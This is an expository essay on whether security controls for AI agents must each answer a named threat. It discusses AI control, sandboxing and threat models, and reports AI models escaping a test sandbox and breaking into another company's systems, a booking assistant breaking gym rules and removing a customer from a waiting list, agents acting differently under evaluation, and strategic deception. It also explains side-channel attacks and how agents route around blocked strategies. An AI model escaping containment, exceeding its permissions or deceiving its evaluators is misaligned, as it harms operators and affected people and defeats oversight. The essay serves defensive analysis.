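# Must every security control answer a named threat when the adversary is an AI that may outthink its defenders?

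## Controls, threats and an AI treated as the adversary

Suppose a company runs two hundred AI agents. Each is a language model connected to tools, so it can plan a task, run programs, send messages and change records with little human help. One rule caps each agent's daily computing time. Long jobs hit the cap and fail, and staff spend several hours a week granting exceptions. The engineer who wrote the rule has left, and at the yearly security review nobody can name an attack that the cap would stop. The company has to decide whether to keep the rule.

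Security engineers would often remove a cap with no stated purpose. Every security measure takes money and attention and adds one more thing that can break, so they ask which threat it answers and drop it if nobody can name one. This habit, called pruning here, is more complicated when the attack might come from the AI agents themselves. A model more capable than the people guarding it could find a route that nobody wrote down, and the unexplained cap might happen to block that route. The company might also keep paying for a cap that blocks no such route.

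Official advice leans towards keeping the cap but doesn't settle the matter. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends limiting the resources an agent can use, because such limits interrupt long-running tasks and "disrupt malicious workflows". It doesn't specify which workflows.

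A story quoted in *AI safety mindset*, a page from Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI safety, also favours caution. Companies that sent automatic email and wanted no answers used to give donotreply@donotreply.com as the sender, although they did not own that domain. Somebody registered it and began to receive the stray mail, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A clever engineer could have predicted what would arrive there, but a merely tidy one would have been just as safe, having picked another address without any idea of the danger. The story supports the computing cap only in part, because changing a sender's address takes almost no effort and few people would demand a named threat before doing it, whereas the cap takes up hours every week.

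### The basic terms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects security definitions from government documents in its *Glossary*, which gives several meanings for many of these words and includes a warning against treating any of them as official. From here on, a control means any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. This is close to the broadest definition in NIST's entry for *security control and privacy control*, which covers policies and organisational structures as well as machinery. The computing cap is a control, and so is a requirement that two people approve each large payment.

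A threat model is a written account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and by which routes. (In NIST's *threat modeling* entry, the exercise covers the defence as well as the attack.) One line of the company's threat model might describe an outsider who tries to get malware onto its machines by hiding instructions in an email that a mail-reading agent will open. This is called prompt injection, and the Australian Signals Directorate gives nearly the same example. The line counts as a named threat because it is specific enough to test. The team can send such an email to a test agent and see whether the mail filter stops it. "The agents might do something strange" is a reasonable worry, but it is too vague for any test to show whether the computing cap answers it.

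If the filter misses the email, a ban on installing new software may still stop the malware, and an alarm on unusual downloads may catch whatever slips past the ban. Each of these controls is a layer, one of several that an attack must get past.

NIST defines a system's attack surface as the set of points where an attacker can try to enter the system, cause an effect on it or get data out. For the two hundred agents, it includes the mailbox, the web-search tool and any memory the agents share. Researchers have proposed ways to measure the attack surface, but the rough idea that each new connection adds to it is enough for now.

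A sandbox is an isolated computer, real or simulated, for running code that nobody yet trusts. The example in NIST's *Sandbox* entry is the Java applet, a small program that usually had no access to the file system or the network. Developers put AI agents in sandboxes for much the same reason, often without internet access.

Sandboxes are software, and software has flaws. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The *zero-day vulnerability* entry from SNIA, a trade association for data storage, defines the term by what the vendor knows, so an attacker could have known about the flaw for years. AI models can exploit zero-days too. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its own models left a test sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

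Red teaming means authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. NIST's *red team* entry describes a group of people who emulate an adversary and also show the defenders what works. The company might pay three outsiders to spend a week trying to make a copy of the mail agent leak a document. If they succeed, the company can add the attack to its threat model. A failure would show only that these three people couldn't do it in a week.

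### How a model differs from a human intruder

AI control is the whole set of measures outside a model that limit the harm it could do even if it worked against its operators. In *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, described the idea to security professionals as building safety measures that hold up even if the AIs try to subvert them, and treating the models as potential insider threats.

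Working this way does not require believing that a given model is hostile. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they force a restart, which is harmful without any malice. The agencies also write that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, are more cautious about motive and suggest that what looks like calculated deceit may come from ambiguous prompts or patterns in the training data. A cap on computing time works the same whether or not the deceit is deliberate. The uncertainty affects the threat model more, because one of its entries is what the attacker wants. For human insiders, that entry draws on more than a century of behavioural research and decades of staff vetting, and Martin and Mercer find no comparable body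 of knowledge about AI systems.

The comparison with insiders is useful mainly because of access. A burglar or a hacker has to get in, whereas an insider, as Martin and Mercer define the word, is a person who already has legitimate access and betrays the trust that came with it. They note that the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Shlegeris develops the contrast in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*. Facebook has an enormous number of users, so it relies on automatic limits, which must prevent anything a user types into a new post from opening a stranger's private messages. Its engineers need far wider access, and the company relies on their colleagues to review code and approve sensitive commands. These checks take human labour, but there are few engineers, and any who probe the defences risk dismissal or arrest.

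AI agents inside a company may pose the difficulties of both engineers and users. Shlegeris thinks they will need access as broad as an engineer's and will outnumber the people watching them, as users do. He says he is unsure about the access claim, which matters because if agents can do most of their work through a few narrow, well-guarded tools, automatic limits like those on Facebook's users will do much to contain them. For now, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners avoid the problem by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which rules out much of what companies want agents for.

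The faster an adversary acts, the smaller the share of its actions a human reviewer can check. "AI is systematically different from humans," Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, told Fortune in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself* (2026). The magazine's first example was that agents may act far faster and at greater scale than one rogue employee. A reviewer who reads fifty actions an hour is a real obstacle to a dishonest clerk. If two hundred agents each take fifty actions a minute, the same reviewer sees less than one action in ten thousand.

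Human spies and AI models also differ in skill. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* points out that a company has a decent idea of what a human spy can do, whereas a model's attacks are harder to predict because it might have abilities above the human level that its developers have not discovered. This difference is the biggest problem for pruning, because a threat model lists what its authors can imagine an attacker doing.

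Defenders also have advantages. They can run automated tests on a model very quickly and as often as they like, as Martin and Mercer note, and no employee would put up with that. The tests' value depends on the model behaving as it would at work, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. In *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind derive their defences from a list of threats and expect control "to become infeasible" against vastly superintelligent AI.

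### Three meanings of minimalism

Engineers could make the defence for the two hundred agents leaner by deleting a control, such as the computing cap. They could also disconnect an exposed feature that the agents hardly use, such as a web-search tool, or withdraw a permission the agents don't need, such as the right to delete invoices they only have to read. Engineers praise all of these changes as simplicity. Disconnecting the tool or withdrawing the right gives an attacker less to work with, but deleting the cap may give the attacker more.

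The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to have only the minimum privileges for their task, and tools only from an approved list. In the same document, they ask for "multiple, overlapping layers" of security controls. These requests are compatible because minimum privilege restricts what the agent can do without limiting the number of controls around it.

One of their invented scenarios shows why permissions matter when the threat list is incomplete. A company gives an update agent broad write access to its file system so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow both. If it could have written only where patches go, the log cleanup would have failed, even if nobody on the security team had thought of such a request.

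Deleting a control can also strengthen a defence if the control was doing damage. A program that monitors every agent's messages has flaws of its own and has access to everything the agents write. An old example from cryptography, retold on Arbital, is the reflector added to the German Enigma cipher machine in 1926. It sent each letter back through the wheels for another round of scrambling. This made the cipher more complicated but easier to break, because no letter could be encrypted as itself, and codebreakers made great use of that regularity. The parallel is loose, since a reflector is part of a cipher and not a separate layer, but it shows that adding a protection can fail to make a system safer.

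The meanings can also conflict, because a limit on permissions is itself a control. If the team removes the rule against deleting invoices because nobody can say why an agent would want to delete one, there are fewer controls but the agent has more permissions. The team could still call this simplification, even though it contradicts the advice on least privilege.

### Unlisted and unforeseeable attacks

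An unlisted attack is one missing from the defenders' threat model. The team may have run out of time, had no one who knew the field, or judged the attack too unlikely to write down. An unforeseeable attack is an unlisted attack that competent defenders could not have listed with the knowledge they had. Much of the argument about pruning depends on which kind a capable model is likely to produce, because the remedies differ. To catch foreseeable attacks it has missed, the company can improve its list using outside reviewers and reports of incidents elsewhere. A better list doesn't help against unforeseeable attacks, so the company has to either keep the agents away from anything valuable or rely on generic controls, such as isolation, logging or the computing cap, which are meant to work whatever the attack is.

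The lists of known threats have gaps. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to build their threat models from public catalogues of attacks on AI systems, but cautions that existing catalogues concentrate on the weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. The agencies also write that complex models can behave in ways that even their creators did not foresee. Neither remark shows that any threat is impossible to foresee. The lists are short because the field is young, and somebody else could perhaps have foreseen what the creators did not.

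A small incident from August 2026 shows the difference between the two ideas. An AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. Its user had asked for a booking but had not approved either action. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the Australian authorities linked the case to a risk described in guidance they had published in May, that agents find loopholes which achieve the task but defeat its purpose. A careful reader of that guidance could have considered this possibility, whether or not anyone at the gym had.

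Such a reader could probably have written down "the assistant breaks booking rules to get its user a place", but probably not the waiting list. Almost every attack is unforeseeable if described in enough detail, and none is if the description is as loose as "an agent misuses its access". A threat counts as named when it is described in enough detail for a team to test a control against it. Nobody can list a particular zero-day before someone finds it, but "an agent gets out of the sandbox through some flaw in the software around it" is specific enough, because the team can open a gap on purpose and see whether the next layer catches a test agent on the outside. By that standard, an attack through an unknown flaw may still be foreseeable. Nearly every route looks obvious after a failure, so a dated document from before the event is better evidence that an attack was foreseeable than anyone's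 later opinion.

People take four positions on the computing cap. Some would remove it until somebody names a threat that it answers. Others reply that no list can cover an adversary smarter than the people who wrote it, so the lack of a named threat proves little about whether the cap is needed. A third group cares less about the number of controls than about leaving the adversary fewer ways to act. A fourth would have the team justify the cap by the adversary's abilities, stated assumptions and the outcomes the cap must prevent, without a list of attacks. The groups disagree partly over facts: how many attacks red teaming misses, whether recent failures were unforeseeable or only unlisted, whether another layer adds protection, and how much of a burden it imposes.

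## The case for keeping only controls that answer a named threat

People who would remove the computing cap object that staff lose hours to it every week, while the company cannot find out whether it does anything because nobody has said what it is for. They can make this objection without believing that the cap does nothing. They think anyone who wants to keep a control should name a threat and show that the control does something about it. Otherwise, they would spend the money on a problem the company knows it has.

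### Tracing controls to threats in formal standards

Security standards have a similar requirement. One example is ISO/IEC 15408, an international standard for evaluating products such as operating systems, which engineers call the Common Criteria. Under the Common Criteria (2022), whoever specifies a product's security first describes the problem in terms of threats, the organisation's own security policies, and assumptions about where the product will run. Each threat description must identify an agent, a harmful action, and the thing of value the action affects. The specifier then writes security objectives, which are short statements of what the product or its surroundings must achieve, and traces each one back to those threats, policies or assumptions.

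The standard allows "no spurious objectives", meaning objectives that trace to nothing, and requires at least one objective to address each threat. In its example, threat T17 is somebody reading confidential information on its way from A to B. Objective OT12 is that the product keeps everything sent between A and B confidential, and the author records that OT12 counters T17. Every detailed requirement must in turn trace to an objective. Countering a threat can mean making it rarer or limiting the damage, so backups and alarms qualify.

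This rule is looser than pruning, because an objective can trace to a policy instead of a threat. If the company has a policy of limiting its computing bill, the cap traces to that policy, and the finance department should probably set the number. But a team could abuse the rule by writing the cap into a policy and then tracing the cap to it.

ISO/IEC 27001 (*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, 2022) applies to whole organisations. An organisation following the standard assesses its risks, works out which controls it needs to treat them, and then checks an annex of possible controls for any it has overlooked. It records the necessary controls in a Statement of Applicability, with the reason for including each, whether each is in place, and the reason for leaving out any control in the annex. The SecAware blog's *The dreaded Statement of Applicability (LONG)* (2022)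 takes this to mean that an organisation cannot adopt a generic set of controls just because somebody recommended it.

US federal agencies work in the opposite direction. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* gives them ready-made sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. They then adjust the set to their circumstances, a process NIST calls tailoring. Tailoring can "eliminate unnecessary controls", but an agency may not remove controls arbitrarily. It must record its reasons in the system's security plan, and the responsible officials must approve them.

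The Common Criteria require a justification from whoever adds a measure, NIST requires one from whoever removes a measure from the baseline, and ISO/IEC 27001 requires one in both cases. All three support tracing more strongly than pruning. If the cap were part of a NIST baseline, the fact that nobody remembers its purpose would hardly count as a sound rationale for removing it.

Controls can also be traced to threats on a large scale. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope* describes a project that links NIST's catalogue of controls to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers use. The project gives a reason for including or excluding each family of controls. It leaves out some attacks, such as those on routers and switches and anything an attacker does before gaining access. A control with no link in such a mapping may therefore answer a threat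 that the mapping doesn't cover.

### A small tracing table

Suppose the company with two hundred agents names three threats:

- T1: an outsider hides instructions in an email, and the mail agent installs malware.
- T2: a forged message leads an agent to pay a supplier's invoice into the wrong account.
- T3: an agent gets out of its sandbox through a flaw in the software around it.

The team then lists five of its controls against them.

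| Control | Threat it answers | How the team can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | T1 | Send a test agent an email with hidden instructions |
| Ban on installing new software | T1 | Tell a test agent to install a harmless program |
| Two people approve each large payment | T2 | Submit a request with a changed account number |
| Alarm on agent activity outside the sandbox | T3 | Open a gap on purpose and run a test agent outside |
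| Daily computing cap | None | No test until somebody names a threat |

The table links the cap to no threat, and the Australian advice on such limits does not identify one either. The table also shows only one control each for T2 and T3, which the team might have missed if it had only counted its five controls.

### What goes wrong without a named threat

A test needs an attack and an expected result, and the cap has neither. The team can check that the cap stops a job at the limit, but not whether the limit should be two hours or ten. When the threat is known, engineers can set such numbers sensibly. For example, many websites refuse passwords on a list of common ones. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) advises against making that list enormous, because it defends against people guessing passwords online, and a limit on failed attempts already restricts them.

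Naming the threat also lets the company know when it can drop a control. *Threats & Controls*, from the industry group Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), recommends that a team look first at what a technology can do, then at the threats to those capabilities, and only then at controls. It also recommends tying each threat to something specific, such as a capability or a location, so that the team can drop the control once that thing is gone. If the company disconnects the mail agent, T1 disappears and the company can remove the mail filter, but no similar event could ever justify removing the cap.

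In practice, organisations find it hard to retire even controls they no longer need. SecAware blog's *Metric of the week #48* describes firms where controls become permanent fixtures. Each new risk analysis adds some, nobody gets around to thinning them out, and after a few years there are controls that nobody understands, needs or supports. The blog proposes measuring the share of controls that have "ossified" in this way, then admits that counting them is tedious. (Is antivirus software on a thousand computers one control or a thousand?)

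Dale Peterson, who writes about the security of industrial systems, gives more personal reasons for keeping controls. Dropping a control can look like an admission that buying it was a mistake. Leaving it in place is easy, because the money is already spent and a control that nobody actively uses takes little labour each year. Above all, nobody wants to be the person who removed a control shortly before an incident. Peterson suggests regular reviews built on a question from the management writer Peter Drucker, who asked of any activity whether the roof would cave in if it stopped. The question is less useful for security controls than for most office routines, because a control may do nothing visible for years and then matter a great deal.

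The cap also competes with other controls for money and time. Staff could use the hours they spend on exceptions to run a second check on changed bank details, which the company knows it needs. This argument depends only on the company having a fixed budget and one known gap in its defenses, not on what layers cost in general.

A control that answers no named threat can also create false comfort, which is hard to measure. A manager who hears that the agents are "capped, filtered and monitored" may agree to give them wider access, although nobody knows of an attack that the cap would stop. If so, the cap has made the company less safe, even though it worked as designed.

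### Why no observation can show that a control is unnecessary

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley gives a logical explanation for why controls build up. He starts from the fact that people can observe that a system is insecure when it fails, but can never observe that it is secure.

To say that a control such as the cap is necessary for security is to say that every system that will never come to harm has that control. To refute this for the cap, somebody would have to show that a system without it will never come to harm. Nobody can show that, because a system that has run for ten years without trouble may still fail tomorrow. To say that the cap is sufficient for security is to say that no system with the cap will ever come to harm, and a single breach of a capped system refutes that.

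A new attack, or even speculation about one, can therefore justify adding a control, but no observation can justify removing one. Herley mentions having used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Anyone who believes such passwords are insecure can reply that his account has not been compromised yet.

A more modest claim is that a control improves security without being strictly necessary. This seems easy to check by comparing people who use the control with people who don't. If the two groups fare equally well, though, defenders of the control have at least three replies, and each can be right:

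- The control may be a backup. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks.
- Attackers may be using a cheaper route for now and could switch later.
- The attack may be too rare to show up. If it hits one user in a million each year, a fair comparison would mean watching millions of users for several years.

When no result would count against the control, the claim that it helps is as unfalsifiable as the claim that it is necessary.

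Treating a sufficient control as necessary can have absurd consequences. A separate strong password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to others. If people treat it as necessary, by Herley's figures a person with a hundred accounts has to memorise about 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi. Nobody can rank the advice by importance either, because each item depends on its own untested assumptions. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed widely about which recommendations mattered most. Even small questions stay open. In the slides for a talk, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Herley recalls a 2009 dispute over whether websites should hide a password while the user types it. The security writer Bruce Schneier endorsed one view and a week later conceded that he was probably wrong.

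Herley's remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which a control should make a visible difference. The claim "If an email contains hidden instructions, agents behind the filter will install malware less often than agents without it" is worth testing because it could turn out to be false. No test could disprove "The filter helps against a sufficiently motivated attacker", because its supporters can always say that the attacker was not motivated enough.

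This argument is close to the demand for a named threat, but it supports pruning controls less than it may seem to. Herley states that a measure without evidence may still have value. Threat models also have the same weakness as controls, because no observation can refute the assumption that an attacker can do something. A test email can show that the filter works, but not that anybody will ever send such an email. A list of threats can therefore keep growing just as a list of controls can, and somebody still has to judge which threats are likely enough to justify spending money on defenses.

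The argument is stronger on how the company would discover its mistakes, because an incident may reveal that it deleted a cap it needed, but nothing will reveal that it kept one it never needed. This favours deletion wherever incidents are small, visible and easy to recover from. Deleting caps is a poor way to learn which ones are needed when one incident could be ruinous, and Herley accepts that neglecting any defence might be an unacceptable risk for very valuable targets.

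### How forced password changes fell out of favour

Password expiration is a good success story for pruners. For decades, many employers made staff choose a new password every few months. Unlike the cap, this control was aimed at a named threat, somebody who has secretly obtained a password and keeps using it. A forced change should lock that person out. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, reported that after more than 25 years nobody had measured whether it did.

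The researchers obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 disused accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to change their password every three months. Each account came with between 4 and 15 successive passwords. They first unscrambled as many passwords as they could, recovering 31,075. For 7,752 accounts, they then knew at least one password that the user had later replaced.

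For each account, they then picked an old password at random, as if an attacker had stolen it, and a later one as the target. Their software tried to turn the old password into the later one through small changes that people commonly make. They tuned it on four fifths of the accounts and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every account had been in the test group.

When the attacker could make unlimited guesses, the best version of the attack found the later password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds per account on average. Even against a login page that locks after a few failures, a simpler version succeeded in 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average. Users who had once made a small change tended to do it again, and for them the success rate with unlimited guesses rose to 63%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it might be right to abolish forced changes,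 perhaps in return for much stronger passwords.

The study left out accounts for which the researchers could recover no usable password, and those users may have been more careful. Even if the attack would have failed on all of them, the 41% would drop only to about 31% of the full set. The study also had no comparison group of users who were free to keep their passwords, so it cannot show whether forced changes lead people to choose weaker ones. The attack failed on most accounts, so forced changes did stop this attacker more often than not. The case against them is that they burdened every user several times a year for only a partial benefit.

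Official guidance on password resets changed slowly. *NIST's New Password Rule Book*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, records that NIST's older guidelines favoured regular resets. The 2017 edition advised against them. NIST explained in its FAQ on that edition that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to replace them soon and often make the next one similar to the last, which gives a false sense of security. Under the 2025 guidelines, services must not require periodic changes, but they must still force a change when there is evidence of compromise.

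Fifteen years passed between the experiment and the ban, even though the control annoyed nearly everyone who encountered it. This history supports naming threats more directly than deleting controls that have no named threat. Forced changes had a stated purpose, so researchers could test whether they served it, and NIST could keep the part that still did. Nobody would know what experiment to run on the cap, because it has no stated purpose.

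### Applying the rule to AI agents

To apply this to its agents, a company would first list harms, such as lost money or leaked customer records, and then the routes by which an agent could cause each one. It would pay for controls that block those routes, beginning with the worst combinations of harm and likelihood, and would extend the list whenever a test or an incident revealed a new route. Google DeepMind's roadmap already works roughly like this.

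Existing standards need little change to cover AI adversaries. The Common Criteria list "computer processes" as an example of a threat agent, alongside hackers and users, so an AI agent fits the standard form. Tracing controls to threats can also lead to more controls. NIST's baselines do not assume insider threats, and NIST warns that organisations facing them will probably need additional controls. A company that treats its AI agents as possible insiders would therefore have to add controls to the baseline before considering which to remove.

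Pruners do not claim that the list of threats is ever complete. Herley notes that when attackers step outside the defenders' model, the usual response is to keep looking for missed attacks and add them to the list. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) treats this as the normal way for security knowledge to grow. It draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, who thought that scientific theories and even mathematical theorems improve as people find counterexamples. A security claim should likewise stand until somebody breaks it, and then be revised. For AI agents, this approach works only if tests find many of the attacks that matter and the company survives the ones they miss.

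The company could give its staff a month to propose a threat that the cap answers. Somebody might suggest that a hijacked agent could use the company's machines to mine cryptocurrency all night. The team can test this by running an equally demanding but harmless program, measuring how much computing the cap saves, and comparing the cap with a simple alarm on the computing bill. Somebody else might suggest that an agent could use the machines to guess passwords, but a cap measured in hours would do little about that, since Zhang and colleagues needed only seconds. If no proposed threat justifies the cap, the team removes it and records why, along with what would justify restoring it.

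### Threats written to fit the control

One objection is that people can invent a threat for any control they already like. OpenSSF concedes that it is "not uncommon" for an organisation to write controls from experience and "backfill threats" later to justify them. Official guidance has made this easier. The SecAware blog quotes a 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 27005, a companion to ISO/IEC 27001, under which a company could justify every control in its Statement of Applicability with one sentence saying that the risk assessment had found them all necessary. That could satisfy an auditor even if the company had not thought usefully about its defences.

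Writing the threat after the control is sometimes fine. An experienced engineer may install a sensible control by instinct and only later work out what it prevents. But the threat must be specific enough that the control could fail a test against it. The cryptocurrency suggestion came after the cap, and the team could still test it. The company can also have someone other than the control's owner write the threat, and can set the expected result before anyone runs the test.

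These precautions don't remove the problem, because a testable threat may still be far-fetched. With two hundred agents whose abilities nobody fully knows, an inventive employee could probably find a testable threat for almost any control. If the company accepts every such threat, it will remove almost no controls. If it accepts only those it considers likely, whether it keeps the cap depends on its estimate of what the agents might do.

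## The case that a list cannot cover a smarter adversary

The company's staff estimate what its agents might do, but the agents may be better than the staff at finding ways to get things done. If so, a month in which employees try and fail to think of a threat for the computing cap may prove very little, because the agents' best move may be one that no employee would think of. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote many of Arbital's entries on AI, developed this argument mostly with far more capable systems in mind than the company's agents.

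### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its exact moves. Otherwise, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves. But they knew it would try to win and would probably succeed. In Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Yudkowsky names this mixture of confidence and ignorance after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who had trouble writing about minds greater than his own. One editor rejected a story of his, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

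The same entry describes a thought experiment about a second program, RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and its opponent, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those same odds. The opponent's forecast is identical for both programs, but anybody would rather play against RandomBlue. A move that looked unlikely to a good player is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but probably a strong move that the player missed if Deep Blue does.

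A threat model lists the moves an adversary might make, and when the adversary is stronger than the defenders, its moves are what they predict worst. The company's team might be fairly sure that a very capable agent trying to copy the customer records would succeed, without being able to say how. The thought experiment also suggests treating odd entries in the agents' logs differently from odd behaviour in ordinary software, which is usually caused by a bug.

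### The argument in four premises

Applied to the company, the argument runs as follows:

1. Capable agents can find ways of reaching a goal that the security team would not think of.
2. The team's list contains only attacks that somebody has thought of or already seen.
3. An agent that wants a harmful result, and finds the listed routes blocked, will look for the best route still open.
4. In a system as complicated as the company's, at least one such route probably exists.

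If all four are true, blocking every listed attack does not make the company safe, and the lack of a named threat is weak evidence that the cap is useless. The argument does not show that any agent wants a harmful result, but AI control already assumes that one might.

Premise 1 does not require the agents to be smarter than the team. In Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky notes that a program can surprise people by searching among options they find hard to think about, even if it is less competent overall. OpenAI's models have already left a sandbox through a flaw nobody had reported. But an agent that can surprise the team will sometimes use an obvious route if one is open, so blocking a list of obvious routes will stop some attacks by very capable agents.

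Premise 2 is almost true by definition, but an entry on the list can cover more than its author imagined, as the company's entry on sandbox flaws does. The team could also use another model to propose attacks, so the list would not be limited to what humans can imagine. That would help only if the second model were about as capable as the first and reported what it found to the team.

### The closest route left open

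Suppose a support agent's goal is to keep the number of open tickets low, and it starts closing tickets that nobody has answered. The team forbids this, so the agent sends each customer a line of thanks before closing the ticket. The team then requires answers of at least fifty words, so the agent writes longer thank-you messages.

When a rule blocks an optimiser's highest-ranked action, the next best is often a very similar action that the rule just fails to cover. Yudkowsky calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. In his Arbital article of that name, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. The programmers add a penalty for heroin, so the AI switches to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that is on no list, and later to paying humans to administer the heroin. Businesses sometimes do the same when a government bans a profitable practice, switching to one that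 barely complies.

The pattern occurs only when the AI is searching for ways to reach its goal and the domain is too rich for people to describe every similar option. Tic-tac-toe is too simple. If the rule-makers forbid the centre square, they can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is nearly as good.

In a comment on the entry, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that developers were unlikely to build a system that maximises some goal minus a list of bad methods, because the design "looks totally doomed". He saw the problem as a reason to avoid that design and was less inclined to expect it of AI in general. The company's agents are language models, and nobody gave them a formula to maximise. But Premise 3 requires only an agent that keeps trying other ways when one fails, which is much of what makes an agent useful. Experiments are needed to find out how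 persistently a given model does this when the goal is harmful. If it does persist, controls outside the model are at least as exposed to the problem as penalties are, because they leave the model's goal unchanged.

### When a computer system resembles chess

Premise 4 needs only one open route, which can be extremely rare. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, gives the example of a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and so has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, somebody feeding it a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an adversary who understands the program may be able to construct one. Years of trouble-free operation are therefore poor evidence that no route exists. However, the calculation assumes that the bad inputs exist, and in some systems they may not.

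Chess shows how that could happen. No amount of skill lets a bishop move straight ahead, and a player with only a king left cannot win. A player with a big enough advantage in pieces can beat any opponent, although the advantage may have to be bigger than people expect. According to a comment in *shortform 2*, a discussion thread on the website GreaterWrong, the program LeelaQueenOdds starts without its queen and still wins most of its games against humans. It wins even against strong players who can easily beat another program, Stockfish, when they are a queen up, although Stockfish reliably does better than Leela in normal games. If the same is true of agents, their general ability is an imperfect guide to how much they could do with few permissions.

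The company can make parts of its system resemble chess. If the invoice agent can send the payment system only an invoice number and "approve" or "refuse", 500 open invoices allow exactly 1,000 possible messages. The team can go through them all and work out the worst that could happen, and a cleverer agent would have the same 1,000 messages. Yudkowsky accepts this kind of exception, writing that Vingean uncertainty may break down in a very simple and closed domain, where people may already know the best play.

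But the 1,000 messages describe only the payment form. The invoice agent may also write explanations for the staff, who are much harder to model than a form, and it runs on a physical machine. Yudkowsky points out that a perfect tic-tac-toe program can only draw against a competent human, unless it can use its own transistors as a radio and offer a bystander money to punch the human. The example is far-fetched, but it relies on the computer's hardware, which the rules of tic-tac-toe don't describe.

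Defenders may also not know facts that an attack relies on. The entry *strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking someone from the 10th century how people in the 20th might cool a house. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. They would not think of an air conditioner, or expect one to work if they saw the blueprint, because they would not know how pressure relates to temperature. An agent is strongly uncontainable if its best plan uses facts that the defenders don't know, so that they would not recognise it as a good plan even if they read it in advance.

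On the other side, according to the entry, people understand chemistry well enough to be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent cannot turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. It is less clear how far such confidence extends to computers. The entry raises the question of how sure anyone could reasonably be, under optimal conditions, that a sandbox had contained an AI, and whether the answer is more like 20% or 80%.

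### Attacks through channels left out of the model

The best historical support for premise 4 comes from cases where engineers understood their systems in great detail but left a physical effect out of the model, even though the physics was already known.

In an invented example on Arbital, a builder proves mathematically that a password program can only answer "Yep" or "Nope", then puts the machine in a fortress. The program compares each guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. It therefore takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly, so an attacker with enough guesses can work out the password from the delays. The proof is valid, but it covers only what the program answers, not how long it takes. Security engineers call an unintended path for information like this a side channel.

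Real systems had the same weakness. Paul Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that an attacker could recover entire secret keys by timing cryptographic calculations. In a simple version, the computer works through the key bit by bit and does an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. The time this multiplication takes varies a little with the message. An attacker who knows the messages can guess a bit, calculate how long that step should have taken, and check whether the guess explains some of the variation in the measured times. On a 120-megahertz Pentium computer, 250 measurements were enough to tell a right guess from a wrong one in about 88% of trials. Experts already knew that timing could leak information, but as Kocher notes, one would intuitively expect it to reveal only a little, such as how many of the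 key's bits were ones.

In 2018, researchers published two attacks that used timing to get past the basic barriers between programs. Modern processors save time by carrying out instructions before it is clear whether they are needed, then discarding the results if they are not. The discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory, even though the work never happened according to the processor's official description. A program can detect these traces by timing how long it takes to read data.

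Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, used these traces to read the memory of the kernel, the protected core of the operating system. A program with no special permissions could copy up to 503 kilobytes a second from Intel machines, including passwords, and the attack needed no software flaw. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, made the processor guess wrongly while running another program, so that the other program briefly took steps it would not take in a correct run and leaked its secrets. This attack worked on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. Designers had assumed that errors the processor undoes could not affect security.

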